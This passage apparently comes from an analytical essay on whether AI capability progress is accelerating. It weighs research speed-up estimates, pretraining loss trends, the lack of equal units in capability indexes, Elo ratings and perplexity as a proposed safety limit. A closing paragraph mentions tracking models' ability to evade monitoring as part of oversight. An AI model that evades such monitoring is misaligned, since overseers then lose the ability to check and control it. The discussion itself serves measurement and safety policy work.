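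Hiring is another possible cause. Dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. Another researcher favored an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it, so readers can't judge how strong it is.

Cotra argues that researchers must have sped up far more than Anthropic's models did. Suppose more training compute and better algorithms normally contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because the average of 1 and 3 is 2.

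Researchers also need compute to run experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment compute are equally important, so the pace of algorithmic improvement grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that pace takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra estimates that it took four to nine times as much at the start of the speed-up and perhaps takes ten times as much now, because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic employees informally report a factor of about twelve.

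Code output gives a separate estimate of how much faster researchers work. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the newer code is as useful per line as the older code, standard economic models imply that researchers' effective output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

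Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output would fall far short of doubling overall progress. In the example based on Cotra's model, it would speed up algorithmic improvement by 41% and overall progress by about 20%. Kwa gives only a lower limit, so the two estimates are compatible, but the gap between a factor of two and a factor of ten is large. Records of how many useful experiments researchers complete would help more than counts of code, which can grow just because AI writes longer programs.

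### Evidence from training records

Pretraining loss could show which stage of training improved. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, and lower values are better. Developers often express it as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next piece of text.

OpenAI's records support the view that reasoning training caused its 2024 speed-up. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. So most of the progress between them must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning.

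More recently, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has started to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses 13 of these models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the change and by 14% a year after it.

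Capability indexes do not show a similar break for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible reason from a METR note of 5 December. METR hypothesises that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they work, so a better pretrained model may not gain as much on the indexes. The researcher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the break in the loss data may be partly an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

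Even a real break in loss would not show what caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of ordinary research then produced results all at once. Solving the old problems would also have let the company use computing power it had already accumulated. This explanation does not require AI to have sped up research.

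Anthropic's loss curve can help in the same limited way. Kaplan (2026) published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If the curve stayed on its old trend while AECI sped up, the extra progress would probably have come from later training, as nostalgebraist suggests. But AI could also have helped researchers improve that training. Determining whether it did would require dated records of compute, staffing and experiments, and preferably a comparison between similar research teams with and without access to the newest models.

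## The objection that capability has no equal units, and tests that do without them

METR estimates that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This estimate compares points gained at different levels of the index, so it is informative only if a point represents roughly the same amount of capability at each level. In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that no current measure of AI has such equal units. If Lewis is right, we can still rank models, but most claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down have no basis.

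### From test scores to capability

Lewis points out that a test score measures what people care about only indirectly. The score reflects skill at answering the test's questions, and that skill reflects something broader, such as being good at mathematics. Scores still rank people correctly if these connections are loose, but the differences between scores show how far apart people are in ability only if both connections are almost exact. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but that doesn't mean they are 50% better.

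The distances between models in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depend on its assumed link function, the curve that relates capability to benchmark scores. Lewis considers this a minor problem as long as the same curve applies to every benchmark. Another reasonable curve would change the gaps between neighbouring models but probably not the broad trend. Replacing each index value with the model's rank also gives a similar picture, because values and ranks correlate at about 0.97.

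The good agreement with ranks provides limited reassurance, because a trend in ranks depends on how often companies release models. If a company split one large upgrade into a hundred small releases, the best rank would rise sharply without any faster progress. Lewis worries that benchmarks influence the index in a similar way. Their designers choose questions that separate current models and those they expect soon, so the spacing of the benchmarks partly depends on the models.

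Suppose true capability rises by 4, 2 and 1 units in three successive years, and that each year designers produce a new benchmark on which the best score goes from 27% to 73%, a gain of two logits. An analysis that assumed the same slope for every benchmark would show capability rising by the same amount every year. The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark (0.5, 1 and 2 in this example), so it can recover the true slowdown if enough models have scores on more than one benchmark. But this works only if the curves relating score to capability differ only in position and steepness. Lewis doubts that chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks all relate to general capability in the same way.

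Without a shared shape, we are left with something like Mokken scaling, a method named after the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken. It assumes only that expected scores never fall as ability rises. If f is a benchmark's curve, C a model's capability and g any strictly increasing function, then:

f(C) = f(g⁻¹(g(C)))

We can therefore replace every capability C with g(C) and every curve f with f(g⁻¹(·)). The new curves still rise and every predicted score stays the same, so we can't tell the two versions apart, however much benchmark data we collect. The data can determine only the order of the models.

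Testers could instead choose benchmarks with identical slopes, so that one unit of ability adds the same number of logits on each. Lewis calls the result "the right ruler for the wrong thing". Equal steps in the odds of answering questions correctly need not be equal steps in mathematical ability. Yen made a similar argument about school tests in 1986.

Economists have had the same argument about happiness. Surveys ask people whether they are, for example, very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers compare the average happiness of groups. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that the comparison can depend on the scale. Suppose happiness is normally distributed in two groups, with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 in the first, and 0.8 and 1.5 in the second. If we take the exponential of everyone's happiness, the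 averages become 4.5 and 6.9, so the second group is now happier. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research with transformations they considered plausible. Comparing two AI models is safer than comparing two groups because it involves no averaging, but comparing two gains can still depend on the scale.

Lewis doesn't think every rescaling is equally credible. People can rank some gaps by size without a unit. For example, the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Lewis also accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in its 250th power. So the practical question is how uneven the index would have to be to change a particular conclusion.

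### Refitting the index

A commenter on the essay suggested three ways to test these criticisms. Epoch AI could refit the index with other common link functions, score each model using only benchmarks older than the model, or let a benchmark's discrimination depend on whether it came before or after the model.

Lewis replied that the speed-up would probably remain under other link functions and would weaken only mildly with older benchmarks. Neither result would convince Lewis that the index has equal units, but if the speed-up disappeared under another link function, that would be strong evidence against equal units.

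This asymmetry is reasonable for the general objection, because refitting can't show what a unit of capability is worth. But Lewis also makes the narrower claim that changes in the benchmarks may have caused the apparent speed-up of 2024. If the speed-up still appeared under all the proposed checks, that claim would be less likely.

In the test with older benchmarks, a benchmark published a month before a model may still have been designed for models of that generation. Requiring a gap of two years would remove most of this influence, but many of the remaining benchmarks would be saturated. Lewis also suggested using only benchmarks with similar discrimination, or scoring each benchmark by how much multi-step reasoning it requires and checking whether the speed-up disappears after adjusting for that. Even if it did, the result would be open to interpretation, because the most important capabilities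 might depend more on reasoning at higher levels.

### What survives at an abrupt break

Some findings don't depend on equal units. Let θ be ability on one scale and y = g(θ) the same ability on another, where g is smooth and its slope g′ is always positive. By the chain rule, the speed of progress on the new scale is:

y′ = g′(θ)·θ′

Suppose progress changes abruptly from speed v₁ to speed v₂. Ability is the same immediately before and after the change, so g′(θ) is the same too, and it cancels:

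slope ratio = g′(θ)·v₂ / (g′(θ)·v₁) = v₂/v₁

If speed doubles at a sharp break, it doubles on every such scale. On the scale y = e^θ, for example, the speed of y is e^θ times the speed of ability θ. If ability is 2 at the break and its speed doubles from 1 to 2 units a year, the speed of y also doubles, from 7.4 to 14.8.

Pretraining loss and its exponential, perplexity, provide a real example in OpenAI's training records. At the break that Cotra and Denain found in February 2026, loss began to fall 7.1 times as fast. If perplexity was, say, 2.4 there, its rate of decline rose from 0.053 to 0.374 per year, also a factor of 7.1.

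Gradual curvature has no such protection. Differentiating again gives:

y″ = g′(θ)·θ″ + g″(θ)·(θ′)²

The last term comes from the curvature of g, and it can outweigh or cancel the real acceleration θ″. With g = exp, y″ = e^θ(θ″ + (θ′)²). If ability follows θ = ln(1 + t), its growth slows, with values of 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39 at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. On the exponential scale, the same values become 1, 2, 3 and 4, so progress looks steady. This affects part of Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which compared straight lines with smoothly accelerating curves, because a different scale could change which fits best.

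Even at a sharp break, the slope ratio approaches the same value on all scales only as the periods measured on either side shrink toward zero. The next table compares the gain after a given date with the gain before it on the exponential scale, both when speed doubles from 1 to 2 units a year at that date and when it stays at 1.

| Period on each side | Ratio of gains if speed doubles | Ratio of gains if speed is constant |
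|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 months | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 month | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 week | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The ratios approach the true values of 2 and 1 slowly. Measured over a year, even steady progress appears to nearly triple in speed. Trends in AI capability are based on a few record-setting models a year, so analysts have to fit slopes over years rather than weeks. With so few data points, they also can't tell a sharp break from a gradual bend.

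The exponential is an extreme choice, and a milder distortion would change the result less. In Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, the index rose about 19 points before the 2024 break and about 26 after it, and it rose 1.85 times as fast after the break. If an index point gradually lost value over that range, until it represented half as much capability at the end as at the beginning, average speed would have increased by a factor of about 1.3 instead. Removing the speed-up completely would take a severe distortion, in which a point lost roughly three quarters of its value.

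### Breaks caused by a join between benchmarks

The cancellation at a break requires g to be smooth. If g has a corner at exactly that level of ability, it has one slope below the corner and another above it:

measured slope ratio = (slope of g above the corner / slope of g below it) × (v₂/v₁)

Joining an old set of benchmarks to a new one incorrectly can create such a corner in the trend, just as getting the unit wrong can when testers link school tests. If the statistical model underestimates the slope of the new benchmarks by a factor of 1.85, steady progress appears to speed up by that factor at the join.

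Lewis suspects that something similar happened in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models and many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. In Lewis's analysis, benchmarks released from 2024 on discriminate about 1.5 times as strongly as older ones, or about twice as strongly without the ECI's penalty on large values. The index estimates these slopes and can allow for them, so steeper slopes aren't an error in themselves. But Lewis worries that the new benchmarks tilted the whole scale towards the strengths of reasoning models.

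Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive and offers a less troubling explanation. Most of the tested models have index values around 150, so scores on much easier or harder benchmarks are mainly near the ceiling or floor, which could make the estimated slopes for those benchmarks too shallow.

METR's time horizon may also join two different kinds of task. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the horizon's growth accelerated by 40% in October 2024, and treats this as consistent with the break in the index. But roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are very short and take a single step, while most of the others are longer. Lewis found that progress speeds up at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the long ones.

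Longer tasks may separate models more sharply because every step has to succeed. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task with 20 such steps rises from 12% to 36%. METR's original method fits one curve to short and long tasks together, which can give odd results. When Lewis changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed all the short tasks it had failed, the model's time horizon fell by about 25%. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it fell to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

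If both measures have this problem, their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems. The agreement between results on METR's original tasks and its January 2026 set also adds little evidence, because the revised set still combines short and long tasks.

We can partly separate a faulty join from a real speed-up by comparing companies. A faulty join affects every company's models at the same level of ability, whereas a change in research practice happens at a particular time. Anthropic's trend did not speed up noticeably in 2024, although its models were then about as capable as OpenAI's were when OpenAI's trend sped up. This counts against a faulty join at one fixed level, but it doesn't rule out a tilt towards reasoning, because OpenAI introduced reasoning models first and would have benefited first.

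### Two developers crossing the same stretch

Another comparison requires neither a choice of scale nor a sharp break. We choose two levels of ability and measure how long each developer takes to get from the lower to the higher. Suppose the leading company takes two years, from January 2023 to January 2025, and a follower takes one year, from July 2024 to July 2025.

| Scale | Lower level | Higher level | Leader's speed per year | Follower's speed per year | Ratio |
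|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| e^θ | 20 | 148 | 64 | 128 | 2 |

The ratio is the same on every scale because both companies cover the same distance, so the distance cancels. We don't even need numbers for ability. Two existing models can mark the ends of the distance, and then we only need to know whether other models are better or worse than each of those two.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet can serve as markers. They score 130 and 140 on Anthropic's index, according to *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese column on pretraining loss. Anthropic released them about eight months apart, in June 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, scores below both at 127, and its o1, from December 2024, scores above both at 142.5. OpenAI therefore took at most seven months to cover the range that took Anthropic eight. A more precise figure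 would require interpolating between GPT-4o and o1, which would again require equal units.

A one-month difference is too small to mean much, especially since the delay between finishing a model's training and releasing it varies. The comparison also can't show acceleration, because both companies crossed the stretch at almost the same time. We would need a company that crossed it later and faster.

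Even a much faster follower wouldn't show that the frontier is accelerating. The frontier crosses each stretch only once, so we can't compare two frontier crossings of the same stretch. Followers also have advantages the leader lacked, such as published methods to copy, experienced staff to hire, cheaper hardware and the leader's outputs to train on. If these advantages always halved the time required, the follower in the table would be twice as fast without any general acceleration.

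Adding more followers doesn't solve this problem. A company that crosses a given stretch of capability later is also further behind the leader, so it benefits both from any general speed-up and from having more to copy. Separating the two effects would require an outside estimate of how much easier it is to follow than to lead. Fast followers are still useful evidence about how long a lead lasts.

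### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, best known from chess, have clearer units than most measures of AI. If two players have ratings S_A and S_B, the expected result for player A is:

1/(1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

The expected result is the probability of winning, with a draw counted as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected result of 64%, and every additional 120 points doubles the odds. Apart from its units, the formula is the same as the one-parameter model of item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question.

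Game results can test the formula, which predicts that if player B is 100 points above player A, and C is 100 points above B, C will score 76% against A. According to Lewis, chess ratings moved from a normal to a logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmark scores near 0% or 100% are usually too noisy to show which curve fits better.

Elo suits chess because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning, but most work has no opponent. If one model beats another at coding contests with odds of 1,000 to 1, it isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at coding. The odds also depend on the contest. On easy questions, two chatbots may both give good answers, so users have little reason to prefer either, even if one is far more capable on hard questions.

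Elo doesn't settle whether capability is accelerating either, because the answer depends on the scale, as it does with the two ways of writing the Rasch model. A gain of 120 points every year is steady progress in Elo but exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Elo ratings can be useful for forecasting without having equal units of capability. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses models' release dates to predict their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbots' answers, and then uses those ratings to predict benchmark scores. For this purpose, the ratings only have to predict the scores accurately.

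Lewis thinks economic measures may be the least bad, because people care about them directly. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product. One commenter noted that if its current trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

### Prediction loss

Pretraining loss has a natural unit and requires no assumed link function. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a fall of 0.1 means that the probability given to the correct piece rose by about 10.5%, on a geometric average. Loss has no ceiling like that of percentage scores, but it has a floor, because some of any text is unpredictable.

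In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety limits. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a newer model that produced breakthroughs on open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further important capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which ones.

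This uncertainty is the main obstacle to using loss as a scale of capability. A fall in loss measures how much better a model predicts text, but not what the improvement lets it do. Cornelißen reports that Pachocki acknowledges this, and also that nobody knows how low loss can go. Near its minimum, a small fall in loss might represent a large advance in capability.

The position of the floor can change the relative size of two gains. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by 0.15, or 1.9 times as much, from GPT-4 to the newer model. If instead each halving of the distance to the floor counts as equal progress, the later gain is 2.1 times as large as the earlier one with a floor of 0, 2.6 times with a floor of 0.5 and 3.2 times with a floor of 0.65.

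Comparisons between models can also go wrong if developers change how they divide text into pieces, called tokens. If a passage has 250 tokens and an average loss of 0.90 per token, its total loss is 225. If a new method divides it into 225 longer tokens, and the model predicts the passage equally well, the average rises to 1.00. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An uncorrected change could hide progress between them, but it would not by itself explain the break in 2026. Developers also measure loss on different texts, so OpenAI's figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

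The strongest evidence that loss doesn't measure overall capability comes from Anthropic's reply of 4 December, in which Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Kaplan also compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's index. The table's loss values are from 极客慢生活.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
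|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3, as measured by loss, but scores 12 points lower on the index. Changing the units of either measure would not change which model it ranks higher, so loss and the index must be measuring different things.

Kaplan also objects that developers could evade a limit on loss by changing training so that the loss looks worse without weakening the model. The limit might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan therefore wants to track loss alongside models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. But measuring overall capability brings back the problem of units that loss was supposed to avoid.
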